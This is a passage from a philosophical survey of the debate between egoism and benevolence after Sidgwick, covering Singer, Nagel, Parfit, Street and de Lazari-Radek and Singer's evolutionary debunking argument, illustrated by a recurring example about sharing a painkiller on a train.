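- It might simply be what its supporters prefer. Then the group should weigh that preference along with everybody else's.
- It might be a true moral principle, whatever its consequences. Singer found it mysterious how such truths could exist independently of living creatures and still give them reasons to act.

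He argues in the same way against treating conventional rules as valid in their own right, so Anna's promise to Clare would matter only for its effects.

The reply to the second answer assumes that everyone's preferences should be weighed equally, which the egoist rejects. The reply to the third would count equally against Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, and Singer no longer relies on that reply. In his preface to the 2011 edition, he says he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics. But if benevolence can be an objective truth, so can egoism, so he needed another way to exclude egoism, which he later looked for in evolution.

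Singer also asks why any group of rational beings would adopt a principle that might be disastrous for them all. The risk of disaster is a good reason for a group to praise helpfulness and punish selfishness. But this reason appeals to the members' own interests, so it supports only as much concern as they need from one another. It gives them little reason to care about an outsider who can do nothing for the group, and it gives Anna no reason to obey on a train where nobody will find out. Singer says he is asking how a group might choose a morality, not what it is rational for an individual to do.

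### Reasoning, trade and safety

A tendency can be real even if no step in it is logically compulsory, so history might still support Singer. He admits that the early part of his story is speculation, since "ideas leave no fossils". His better-documented examples are mixed, because in some of them people reason well but go no further than general rules. English judges have argued for centuries about how to apply precedents, sometimes as carefully as any philosopher, without going on to consider whether everyone's interests count equally. Customs that are general in form can still oppress women or the poor, and the oppressed often accept them.

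Singer also cites the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development in several cultures. Many of his students went through a period of relativism when they first saw that their views came from custom, but all eventually concluded that morality has some rational basis. This suggests that people who start questioning custom do not usually stop at "everyone to his own customs". It does not show that they arrive at equal concern, since one can think that promises or rights have a rational basis.

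Singer takes his example of change in whole societies from Gunnar Myrdal's study of American racism, *An American Dilemma* (1944). Myrdal thought that racist attitudes were weakening because of greater social mobility, more intellectual communication and more public discussion. Discussion fits Singer's account well. But people who move also acquire new neighbours, workmates and customers, and so have a practical interest in getting along with them. If mobility and discussion increase together, we cannot tell from the change in attitudes how much was due to argument and how much to trade or the wish to avoid conflict.

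Concern for those who can offer nothing in return would be better evidence that reasoning widens concern. If people widen their concern only to trade safely with others, they should not extend it to anyone who has nothing to sell and poses no threat. Singer opens his book with a passage from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, in which the circle of concern grows from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Hens neither trade with people nor threaten them, so trade and safety cannot easily explain why anyone cares about hens, but sympathy can explain it at least as well as reasoning can. That concern also hasn't gone very far where it would be expensive. Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and fifty years later he was still writing about the unnecessary suffering of hundreds of billions of animals in factory farms.

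## 1970–2011: Nagel and Parfit on time, persons and reasons

Hare, Harsanyi and Singer each began from some form of impartiality, and Anna can refuse to start there. But she already gives up present comfort for the sake of her future when she goes to the dentist and saves for her old age. Sidgwick argued that if the utilitarian has to explain why anyone should sacrifice his own happiness for another person's greater happiness, it is fair to ask the egoist why anyone should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one later.

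Sidgwick thought the question especially awkward for followers of Hume, who held that the permanent "I" is a fiction and that a person is only a series of connected feelings. On that view, it is unclear why one part of the series should care about another part of the same series any more than about a different series. Sidgwick did not pursue the question, because in the common-sense view no one needs reasons to look after his own interest. A century later, Thomas Nagel used the comparison between times and persons to argue that prudence and altruism have the same source. Derek Parfit used it to argue that egoism is an unstable compromise.

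### Nagel on reasons without dates

Suppose that Anna will spend next July in Rome and will need to speak Italian there. She seems to have a reason to start learning now. A follower of Hume will say that she has this reason only if she already wants something the lessons would serve, such as an enjoyable summer. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the desire can instead depend on the reason. Some desires, like hunger, arise in us without deliberation. Others result from deliberation, and we attribute them to a person because she has seen a reason to act. If Anna signs up for lessons, she wants to learn Italian, but she may want to because she has seen that she will need it.

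Nagel also asked what would follow if only present desires gave people reasons. Someone could know in January that she will have excellent reasons to speak Italian in July, yet have no reason to prepare. If her January desires conflict with her July ones, she may even have reason to obstruct her later self. She would have to do so cleverly, because in July she will have reason to undo the damage. Nagel thought no acceptable theory of rationality could allow people to plot against their future selves.

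Nagel holds that reasons do not depend on the date. In January Anna thinks "I will have a reason to speak Italian in July", and in July she thinks "I have a reason to speak Italian now". Both thoughts are about the same reason. When she accepts that reason in July, she accepts a justification for acting on it. If she accepts no such justification in January, she treats July as less real than January, which she cannot do if she regards the present as just one time among others.

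This supports the axiom of prudence but not egoism, because it leaves open whose good the reasons must concern. If Anna will have a reason in July to help a friend, she also has a reason in January to prepare.

### From times to persons

Nagel thought that reasons do not depend on the person either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out his general formula for a reason, which says roughly:

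For every person p and event A, if R is true of A, then p has a reason to promote A.

R is the feature that makes the event worth promoting. If R is "it relieves somebody's pain", then everyone who can promote Ben's relief has a reason to do so. If R is "it relieves p's pain", each person has a reason to promote only his own relief. The first reason is agent-neutral and the second is agent-relative, although Nagel then called them "objective" and "subjective". He claimed that all genuine reasons are agent-neutral, and his argument went roughly like this:

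1. Anna can think about the world without saying who in it she is. She can think of herself as "the woman by the window", one person among others who are equally real.
2. When she judges "I have a reason to relieve my headache", she accepts a justification for doing something about it.
3. If she really is just one person among others, she must be able to make the same judgement about the woman by the window, with the same power to justify action, before adding "and that woman is me".
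4. An agent-relative reason cannot do this, because it justifies nothing for Anna until she adds that she is the woman by the window.
5. So her reason must be one that she can accept without knowing who she is, such as that somebody's pain will stop. Ben's migraine gives her a reason of the same kind.

Nagel called the alternative practical solipsism, after solipsism, the belief that only oneself is real. Anna believes that Ben is real, but Nagel thought that an egoist cannot judge other people's reasons in the full sense in which she judges her own.

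Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Anna can judge that the woman by the window has a reason to relieve her own headache and that the man across the aisle has a reason to relieve his. She applies the same principle to both and has no doubt that both reasons are real. The judgement about the woman moves her to act only when she adds that she is the woman, as we would expect if the reason is agent-relative. Insisting that the judgement must already justify action by anyone who makes it comes close to assuming that all reasons are agent-neutral.

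Nagel abandoned the argument because of objections that Nicholas Sturgeon published in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nagel may have given up too soon. Powell argues in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail.

Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to defend the conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an impersonal observer who controls everyone's actions and knows every fact about each person, including what it is like to be them. This observer has no reason to favour one person over another. Suppose the observer then becomes one of these people, say Anna. Thomas argues that she learns nothing new, because the observer already knew that Anna feels like Anna, and that she therefore gains no reason to favour herself.

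But learning who one is can change what it makes sense to do. A hospital patient may know that the person in bed 4 must not eat before surgery, and put down her sandwich only when she finds out that she is in bed 4. Nagel could reply that everyone already had a reason to want that patient not to eat, and that she has only learned whose hand she controls. An egoist will say that Anna has also learned whose pain she has special reason to relieve. The egoist's claim may be false, but it does not imply that Ben's pain is less real than Anna's.

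Nagel gave up the argument about persons, which was his proof of benevolence, but kept the argument about times, which supports the axiom of prudence.

### Pain that is bad for anyone

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, lectures he gave in 1979, Nagel defended a weaker claim with a case very like the one on the train. You and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller, and his pain is much more severe than yours. Nagel says you should give him the dose simply because his pain is worse, but he no longer says that refusing would be inconsistent. Hume had written that reason does not forbid a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nagel grants that someone with this preference may not contradict himself, but thinks he is still unreasonable.

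Nagel now compares hypotheses to see which is easiest to believe. Pain might not be bad at all, it might be bad only for the person who has it, or it might simply be bad. If it is not bad at all, nobody has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. If it is bad only for the person who has it, I have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but there is no reason, apart from my own point of view, for me to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how his groaning neighbour's pain could give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel answers that the neighbour's pain is just as awful.

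An egoist may not find the second hypothesis peculiar, since he believes it. Nagel thinks the burden of proof is on the egoist. A person's wish to be rid of pain is not a project that depends on his values, so other people don't obviously need to share his outlook to see that the pain is bad. But Nagel admits that he finds the badness of pain self-evident and has trouble finding anything more certain to support it. This leaves him in much the same position as Sidgwick, because he still has to explain why some people disagree.

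Nagel's claim is also narrower than Sidgwick's axiom. If I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, I have a reason to practise, but other people have only a weak reason to care whether I succeed, which is that success would be pleasant for me and failure painful. Nagel denies that they have a general reason to help me get whatever I want. He includes health, food, physical comfort and basic liberty among the goods that matter to everyone, because people can see the value of these goods without sharing my ambitions.

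Nagel also thinks there may be agent-relative reasons not to mistreat people. In his example, your friends have been badly injured in a car crash on a deserted road. You could save them if an old woman told you where her car keys are, but she has locked herself in the bathroom. You could make her tell you by twisting her grandchild's arm. If all reasons were agent-neutral, you should clearly do it, since a twisted arm is a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without treatment. Nagel finds it hard not to see a serious dilemma here, though he is not sure the reason against twisting the child's arm is genuine.

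This view retains a weak form of benevolence, in which other people's pain and basic needs always give Anna a reason to help, though her ambitions might sometimes outweigh it. On the train she has no ambition at stake, only a headache. Nagel says the value of pleasure and pain is agent-neutral "at least in part", so he allows some extra concern for one's own pain, but not enough for Anna to keep the tablet when the stranger's pain is much worse.

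### Egoism attacked from two sides

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that egoism treats all times alike but not all persons, and asked what could justify this combination. He did not try to derive benevolence from prudence. One of egoism's rivals is the present-aim theory, which holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she cares about when she acts.

Suppose Anna's headache will get worse this evening. She has a tablet that would give her 1 unit of relief if she takes it now, or 3 if she saves it for tonight. It would give Ben 8 units. At the moment, she cares mainly about the pain she is in now.

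| View | Whose good counts? | Does it matter when the good comes? | What Anna has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory | Depends on what she cares about now | Depends on what she cares about now | Take the tablet now |
| Egoism | Only hers | No | Save it for tonight |
| Benevolence | Everyone's equally | No | Give it to Ben |

If a defender of benevolence asks why it should matter that the relief is Anna's, the egoist can reply that Anna is the one who has to act, and that Ben's good need not be a reason for her. A present-aim theorist can use the same reply against the egoist by saying that Anna has to act now, and that tonight's relief need not be a reason for her now. If the egoist answers that a mere difference in time cannot matter to reason, the defender of benevolence will ask why a mere difference between persons should.

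The egoist can still defend treating times and persons differently by arguing that the difference between two times in one life is unlike the difference between two people. If Anna puts up with the pain until tonight, she also gets the benefit, but if she gives the tablet to Ben, nothing compensates her. This is a good reply, and it appeals to the same distinction between individuals that Sidgwick called real and fundamental.

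Parfit's comparison therefore challenges egoism without refuting it, and it does not show which view an egoist should adopt if he abandons egoism. He could become neutral about persons as well as times, and so accept both prudence and benevolence. He could also adopt the present-aim theory, on which neither axiom binds everyone, because some people care about neither their own future nor anyone else's.

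### Personal identity and the further future

The reply about compensation depends on the fact that Anna is the one who feels better tonight. Parfit thought this fact was less deep than most people suppose. On his view, a person's continued existence just consists in facts about a body and brain and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, with no further fact such as the persistence of a soul. The connections include remembering what one did, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping the same beliefs and character.

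Parfit's best-known argument uses a thought experiment in which surgeons divide Anna's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Each half can support her memories and character, so two women wake up, each convinced that she is Anna.

1. If only one of the transplants had succeeded, Anna would have survived as the woman who woke up.
2. When both succeed, Anna cannot be identical to both women, because they are two different people, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
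3. So, strictly speaking, Anna has not survived.
4. But her relation to each woman is just what it would have been if the other transplant had failed, and that would have been as good as surviving. A second success can hardly be as bad as death.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, direct or through overlapping chains, rather than identity. Direct connections vary in strength. Anna at thirty may be very strongly connected to herself tonight and only weakly connected to herself at eighty. If her reason for special concern about her future comes from these connections, she may reasonably care less about her old age than about next year.

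This counts against the rational egoist, who demands equal concern for one's whole future. It does not strictly contradict the axiom of prudence, because Anna would be caring less on account of a weaker connection, not a later date. If she changed very little over fifty years, she would not have this reason to care less. Still, the axiom would be a weaker safeguard for her old age than Sidgwick supposed. Parfit thought morality could make up for this. If a boy starts smoking, knowing that he may suffer for it in fifty years, we might criticise him much as we would if he were harming somebody else, since under the axiom of benevolence the old man's pain counts in full, whoever he is.

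The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks this argument from identity has a better chance than most of justifying lower concern for one's future, but he argues that it justifies only a kind that other people can exploit. The trouble comes from counting both the direct connections, which fade, and the overlapping chains, which do not. Suppose that each provides half of Anna's concern, and that the direct connections halve every year. Her concern for a time t years away is then

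w(t) = ½ + ½ × (½)ᵗ.

She chooses 10 units of good now over 12 in a year, because the 12 count for only 12 × 0.75 = 9. But she prefers 12 units in eleven years to 10 in ten, because at that distance both weights are almost exactly a half. She will change her mind as the time approaches, with no new information, and someone could charge her a small fee for each switch.

Parfit's account does less to help Ben. Anna has strong psychological connections with the woman who will have her headache tonight, and none with him. Parfit also considered a more extreme view, that without a deep further fact nobody has any reason for special concern about his own future. He thought both views were defensible. But even the extreme view only removes a reason for Anna to favour herself, and she might respond by caring about nobody's future. Parfit wrote that he felt closer to other people once he stopped believing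 in the further fact, but this describes his own experience, and benevolence still needs a separate argument.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The arguments so far have mostly taken prudence for granted, but Parfit also tests it by imagining a man who cares about his future as other people do, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the pain will be just as bad. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain in the normal way.

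Parfit judged this pattern of concern irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, also says that the man fails to treat like cases alike, and compares him with another of Parfit's imagined characters, an altruist who cares only about people within a mile of him.

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, distinguishes two oddities in the case. The man treats Tuesdays differently from other days, and he treats the future differently from the present. Podgorski's own example, Garfield, has only the first oddity. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. He is even relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday.

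Garfield seems to be making a mistake, but Podgorski finds it hard to say what it is. It cannot just be that the day of the week is not part of what the pain feels like. Whose pain it is isn't part of what it feels like either, yet few people think it irrational to care more about a pain because it is their child's. If the complaint is that Garfield's preference has no reason behind it, a follower of Hume will answer that basic preferences do not need reasons. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples can be criticised as irrational, but that criticism does not apply to someone who just prefers apples.

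The American philosopher Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that a person's reasons depend ultimately on what that person values. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts, she pointed out that if his preferences really change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. On Monday he has to make it impossible to cancel Tuesday's operation, because by then he will be desperate to cancel it. If he knows all this, plans for it, and has no other values that count against his indifference, then on Street's view he is extremely strange but has made no mistake.

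Nagel thought a theory defective if it permitted plots against one's later self, while Street can treat them as a conflict that the man foresees and accepts. Her reply shows that he can be coherent, but this damages Parfit's argument less than it may seem, because Parfit accused him of arbitrariness rather than incoherence. It also shows that anyone who calls the man irrational must believe, as Sidgwick did, that reason judges ends.

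Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in their book on Sidgwick that someone who bases all reasons on present desires cannot avoid this by appealing to the man's future desires, even though on Tuesday he will badly want the pain to stop. According to Schultz's review, they think that letting future desires give present reasons already relies on a version of the axiom of prudence.

The axiom of prudence binds everyone if Parfit is right, but if Street is right it binds only those whose own values support it. That probably includes nearly every human being but not every possible rational agent. On Street's view, benevolence would also bind only those whose values support it, and far fewer people have values that support equal concern for strangers. Parfit's verdict does not establish benevolence either, because someone who accepts it can still think that a headache's being their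 own is a better reason for concern than its falling on a Wednesday.

### Pain that is over

Caring less about a pain because it is further off is much more common than ignoring Tuesdays. In a well-known Stanford experiment, children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited fifteen minutes, and some did not wait. Parfit called a person with this bias Proximus. Most philosophers think Proximus is irrational, at least if the delay brings no extra uncertainty. Parfit challenged them to say why, when almost everyone has another bias about time that hardly anyone criticises.

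Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he has had his operation. The operation is painful, he has to stay awake for it, and afterwards a drug makes him forget it. The nurse says that he either had ten hours of agony yesterday or will have one hour later today. Parfit would much prefer to have had the ten hours, and most people agree, although this means preferring a life with nine more hours of agony.

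Sidgwick's formula compares "Hereafter" with "Now" and leaves out the past. If the axiom of prudence covers every time in a person's life, almost everyone violates it whenever he is glad that a pain is over. A defender could limit the axiom to decisions, since nobody can decide to have less pain yesterday. But the philosopher Tom Dougherty showed in 2011 that the bias can affect decisions when people also dislike risk. His argument works for a patient whose treatment depends on a coin toss. She does not know how the coin landed, and she will forget any operation she has on Monday. The figures below are minutes of pain:

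| | Monday | Friday, no pills | Friday, first pill | Friday, both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 600 | 60 | 0 | 61 |
| Tails | 0 | 180 | 241 | 181 |

On Sunday all the possible pain is in the future, and heads is much worse than tails. The first pill removes 60 minutes of pain if the coin landed heads and adds 61 if it landed tails. She takes it because it narrows the gap between the two outcomes. On Wednesday she no longer cares about Monday's pain, so tails now looks worse. She takes the second pill, which removes 60 minutes from tails and adds 61 to heads. She is now certain to suffer one more minute of pain than if she had taken neither pill. If she had cared equally about past and future pain, she would have refused the second pill, because heads would still have been worse. But she could also have avoided the loss by not minding risk, and Dougherty presented the case as a puzzle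 rather than as proof that the bias is irrational.

Psychologists have found that people value the future more than the past. Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in *A Wrinkle in Time* (2008) that people asked for more compensation for a future event than for an identical event equally far in the past. The difference appeared when different people judged the two events but disappeared when the same people judged both, which suggested to the psychologists that people themselves considered it irrational. This is some evidence for neutrality, although the participants were putting a price on events, not hoping that an agony was already over.

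Philosophers have also assumed that people are biased toward the future only about their own pleasures and pains. Parfit thought he would be almost as distressed to learn that his mother, far away, had suffered terribly and died as to learn that her suffering was still to come. Some philosophers argued that a bias cannot be rational if it disappears when we think about others. Preston Greene and colleagues tested the assumption in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021). They found that people were biased about their own pleasures and pains but were not always neutral in the other cases, which undermines the argument's premise.

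Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the main arguments on both sides, and suggests that direct intuitions about cases may be the best evidence we have. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* argues that future-bias is neither rational nor irrational. The axiom of prudence is most secure when applied to choices between present and future goods. It no longer looks self-evident when extended to how we feel about the past, and Sidgwick did not need to extend it that far.

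### Reasons that we can compare only roughly

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit returned to Sidgwick's dualism. He agreed that people have both impartial reasons and reasons to care specially about themselves, and he added reasons to care specially about those close to them. But he thought Sidgwick was wrong to treat impartial and personal reasons as impossible to weigh against each other. If Anna could save Ben's life by enduring a slight headache, she would plainly have most reason to save him. If she could save several strangers only by giving up her own life, she might have sufficient reason either to save them or to save herself, meaning that her reasons for each choice would be no weaker than her reasons for the other.

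Parfit held that this often happens when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for oneself or the people one loves, because we can compare such reasons only roughly, even in principle. If 1 unit of Anna's relief balanced exactly 8 of Ben's, a slight increase in his benefit, to 8.1, would require her to give him the tablet. If the comparison is only rough, she could have sufficient reason to keep the tablet or give it to him at 8, at 8.1 and perhaps at 12, and still be required to help him at 100. Similarly, we may think that neither a poet nor a novelist is the better writer, and still think so after one of them publishes another good page.

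Parfit's view permits Anna to favour herself, as Phillips's reading of Sidgwick did, but it gives no exact figure for how much. It does not by itself determine whether she may spare herself an hour of mild pain rather than spare someone else a night of severe pain. Sparing herself seems unlikely to be permissible, since she would be giving up so little to help.

Sidgwick left benevolence and egoism in conflict. Parfit keeps a weak form of benevolence, on which Ben's good gives Anna a reason whatever she wants, but he denies that she must regard Ben's good as much as her own. He also rejects egoism as an account of all her reasons, while allowing that her own good often gives her sufficient reason to act. Schultz reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer found Parfit too complacent about this, and thought he could and should have rejected personal and partial reasons altogether. To reject them,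 de Lazari-Radek and Singer needed grounds for thinking that these reasons only appear to be reasons, and the comparison between times and persons had not provided any.

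## 2005–2012: The argument that evolution discredits egoism but not benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer looked for those grounds in evolutionary theory. They used a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief loses its justification because its cause had no connection with its truth.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, gives the belief that incest is wrong as a standard example. People may have come to believe it because relationships between families, rather than within them, made societies more stable and genetic disorders rarer. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, describes how the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using two forms of contraception. They keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said this was wrong. They mentioned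 inbreeding or harm to the siblings, then remembered that the story excluded both. Many ended by saying they couldn't explain it but just knew. A debunker will say that people would feel this way whether or not the siblings had done anything wrong, so the feeling is poor evidence that they had.

### Darwin's bees

The same worry about morality as a whole is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin suggested that if people were raised like hive-bees, mothers would think it a duty to kill their fertile daughters. If so, our certainty that parents must protect their children seems to depend on what kind of animal we are.

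According to Crisp, Sidgwick answered that this might cast doubt on the particular rules of common-sense morality but not on an abstract principle such as benevolence. A bee that could reason might accept that everyone's good matters equally, and then ask whether killing daughters did more good than harm.

In the *Methods*, Sidgwick explained why he had said so little about the origin of moral beliefs. He said nobody had ever claimed to discredit his axioms by showing that their causes "had a tendency to make them false". He didn't need such a proof against common-sense rules, because he could already see by reflection that they were not self-evident. He even thought that theories of origins supported his view, insofar as they represented moral rules as means to individual and social well-being and so suggested that those rules were subordinate to prudence and benevolence.

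This remark was about the theories of his own day, and it set too high a standard for critics. Suppose I believe there is an even number of passengers on the train because I tossed a coin and it landed heads. The coin had no tendency to make my belief false, but once I learn where the belief came from, I have no reason to keep it. A critic of the axioms would need to show only that the causes of our belief in them had nothing to do with their truth.

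### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, brought this kind of criticism against every claim about value that is supposed to be true independently of our attitudes. That includes moral realism, but also the claim that a person has reason to preserve her own life whatever she happens to care about. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
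2. If there are truths about value that do not depend on our attitudes, then either selection led us towards those truths or it had no connection with them.
3. (First horn) If it had no connection with them, most of our judgements about value are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. (Second horn) If it led us towards them, our ancestors must have left more offspring because they grasped truths about value. This is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one does without such truths.
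5. So we should stop believing in truths about value that do not depend on our attitudes.

To support the first step, Street lists judgements that people accept in very different times and cultures. For example, people think that they have a greater duty to help their own children than to help strangers, and that someone who has treated them well deserves good treatment in return. People could have believed the opposite, but anyone who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help those who have groomed them.

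Street claims that selection shaped simple inclinations of the kind a chimpanzee might have, not that anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". These inclinations then influenced what people came to believe once they could reflect and speak. If we had evolved more like the social insects, we might care intensely about the community and hardly at all about our own survival, and our considered judgements would be different too. She admits that the details are speculative and that her conclusion depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

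On the first horn, Street compares us with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist may reply that people can steer by reflecting on their inclinations and rejecting some of them. Street answers that we can test judgements about value only against other judgements about value. If selection has distorted nearly all of them, we have no sound basis for the test.

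On the second horn, a realist could say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could see what they had reason to do. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so more of their children survived. This would have happened whether or not the judgement was true. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many people now consider mistaken, such as thinking that outsiders deserve worse treatment. The realist can hardly say that people developed that tendency by seeing that it was true.

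Street ties reasons to what each person values, as in her later defence of the man who ignores future Tuesdays, so she does not conclude that nobody has any reasons. On her view, natural selection helped to shape what we value, and there was no independent truth for it to lead us away from.

### Three conditions for trusting an intuition

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), aims to defend objective truth in ethics and settle Sidgwick's dualism with the same argument. According to Hauskeller's *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), they find Street largely persuasive about most of our moral beliefs but do not think her argument applies to the principle of doing what is best for the well-being of all.

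They also agree with Sidgwick that a belief can have a cause and still be rational. As Crisp explains, someone who denied this would undermine his own argument, because his belief in its premises must eventually rest on a self-evident belief, which has causes too. So a debunker has to say what is wrong with the particular cause of a belief.

In their 2014 book on Sidgwick, which contains a revised version of the paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer give three conditions for an intuition to have the highest possible reliability. Schultz quotes them, and they amount to these:

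1. Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers have independently agreed with it.
3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of a psychological process that does not track the truth.

An intuition fails the third condition when believing it would have been just as useful if it were false. Such an intuition may still be true, but we have less reason to rely on it. A belief can be useful and still meet the condition. For example, it was useful for our ancestors to believe that a wolf was nearby, but only because there often was a wolf when they believed it.

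Sidgwick had no condition like the third, and he could not use his own tests to decide whether to give up egoism or benevolence. If only one of them has a debunking explanation, that is a reason to give that one up.

### Why concern for oneself and one's kin fails

Natural selection would obviously favour animals that protect themselves, but why they also help their relatives took longer to explain. Singer quotes Hume's observation that people naturally care most about their own children, then nephews, then cousins, and least about strangers. Hume added that our sense of duty follows the same order. He could not explain this order, but modern biologists explain it by the fact that we share more genes with close relatives than with distant ones.

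The British biologist W. D. Hamilton put the point in a simple rule in 1964. A gene that disposes an animal to help another tends to spread if

r × b > c,

where c is what helping costs the helper in offspring, b is what the other animal gains, and r measures how closely they are related. Suppose that helping costs 1 unit and brings a gain of 8, the same proportion as for Anna's tablet:

| Who is helped | r | r × 8 | More than the cost of 1? |
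|---|---|---|---|
| Child | ½ | 4 | Yes |
| Nephew | ¼ | 2 | Yes |
| First cousin | ⅛ | 1 | No, it is equal |
| Stranger | about 0 | about 0 | No |

Animals can also gain by helping those who will help them later. In Singer's example, one monkey picks parasites from another's back, and then they swap places. Other monkeys may attack one that never returns the favour, or refuse to groom it. Singer thinks human ideas of fairness, cheating and deserved punishment could have grown out of exchanges like this.

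Natural selection can explain why people feel strongly about their own good, care a good deal about their families, and look after friends who are likely to help them in return. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone's good matters more than anyone else's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that these feelings are no evidence for egoism, or for the wider view that each person should put himself and his family first. Crisp later objected that selection favours a mixture of self-concern and concern for kin rather than egoism itself.

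The argument also applies to views less partial than strict egoism. One of Phillips's imagined characters gives his own happiness three times the weight of anyone else's, and Parfit thought Anna could sometimes have sufficient reason to favour herself. Both views depend on the belief that I have an additional reason to pursue a good because it is mine. If natural selection would have produced this belief whether or not it was true, giving my own happiness triple weight is no better supported than ignoring other people altogether.

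### Why equal concern for strangers passes

Ben is not related to Anna, belongs to no group of hers, and will never be able to return the favour. An inherited tendency to give up things for people like him would have no reproductive benefit to offset the loss. Singer thinks it could not have spread by benefiting the human species, since our ancestors competed with each other far more than with sabre-toothed tigers, and competition between whole species is too slow and too rare to have much effect. Smaller groups did compete, so selection may sometimes have favoured sacrifices for one's own group, especially where the group rewarded them. But that would not explain equal concern for outsiders.

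De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need another explanation of why anyone believes in benevolence. They think people reached the belief by reasoning. On their account, reasoning includes recognising when a distinction is arbitrary and understanding self-evident moral truths, as well as drawing valid conclusions.

According to the argument, belief in benevolence is more trustworthy because it was no use to our ancestors. Its uselessness removes the most obvious rival to the explanation that people believe in benevolence because they have seen that it is true. The uselessness is not supposed to make the belief true.

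### Reason as a package

If selection did not favour belief in benevolence, it must still have left us able to reach that belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose that reason comes as a package that evolution could not efficiently divide. Someone who sees three wolves go behind a rock and only two come out is safer keeping away. The ability to reason about numbers helped people in situations like that, and with enough patience the same ability leads to theorems about prime numbers, which gave no such protection. Perhaps creatures unable to discover such theorems would also have reasoned too badly to solve everyday problems. If grasping benevolence belongs to the same package, our ancestors could have been better off with the whole package, even though this one belief tended to reduce their number of descendants.

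They take a further example from Parfit. Suppose that all striped snakes in the area are poisonous and that the snake on the path is striped. To stay alive, I need to believe both things and conclude that the snake is poisonous. I can also recognise that I have a decisive reason to believe this conclusion. It seems clearly true that I have such a reason, but recognising it gives me no further protection from the snake, so selection did not favour that recognition for its own sake. Parfit's example concerns reasons for belief, not action, but it suggests that people can discover truths about reasons even when knowing those truths did not help them survive.

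Street had anticipated a reply of this kind. A realist might suggest that our ability to grasp truths about value is a by-product of some other ability, as our ability to do astrophysics surely is. Street answered that if the other ability has nothing to do with value, it would be an amazing stroke of luck that it gave us access to truths about value. She thought this as unlikely as a fully developed eye appearing by accident while selection favoured something unrelated. If the other ability already included some grasp of value, the realist would have to explain how that grasp evolved, and would be back on the second horn of Street's dilemma.

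Street's comparison with the eye assumes that we need a specialised faculty to detect truths about value. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue instead that we grasp moral truths through our general capacity to know things by reasoning, a possibility they say Street does not directly confront. We evolved to deal with small numbers of wolves, yet nobody thinks it a fluke that we can discover theorems about infinitely many primes. As Crisp puts their reply, if benevolence is also a truth of reason, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, other things being equal.

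De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge in their book that they may be wrong to think moral reasoning comes as a package with our other reasoning abilities. Evolution usually proceeds piece by piece, and mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, so moral reasoning might well be a separate ability too. They say that further research showing there is no such package would undermine their argument.

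### Agreement among traditions

To meet their second condition, de Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to leading thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions, who they think accepted something close to benevolence. These thinkers are a much more varied group than Clarke and Kant, on whom Sidgwick relied. Local custom would be the obvious explanation if only one society had taught equal concern, but agreement among thinkers from societies with very different customs is some evidence that they were all reasoning their way to the same truth.

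The strength of the evidence depends on how independent these thinkers were and how closely they agreed. Christianity grew out of Judaism, and Buddhism arose in the same part of the world as Hinduism, so the five traditions are not entirely independent. Crisp later argued that their teachings are on the whole very distant from the utilitarian principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not rely on agreement alone, since the third condition is what separates benevolence from egoism.

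### How this is meant to end the dualism

The argument about the dualism can be put in five steps:

1. Egoism and benevolence both seem self-evident on reflection, but they conflict.
2. Selection would have led people to find egoism convincing whether or not it was true.
3. There is no similar explanation of why people find benevolence convincing.
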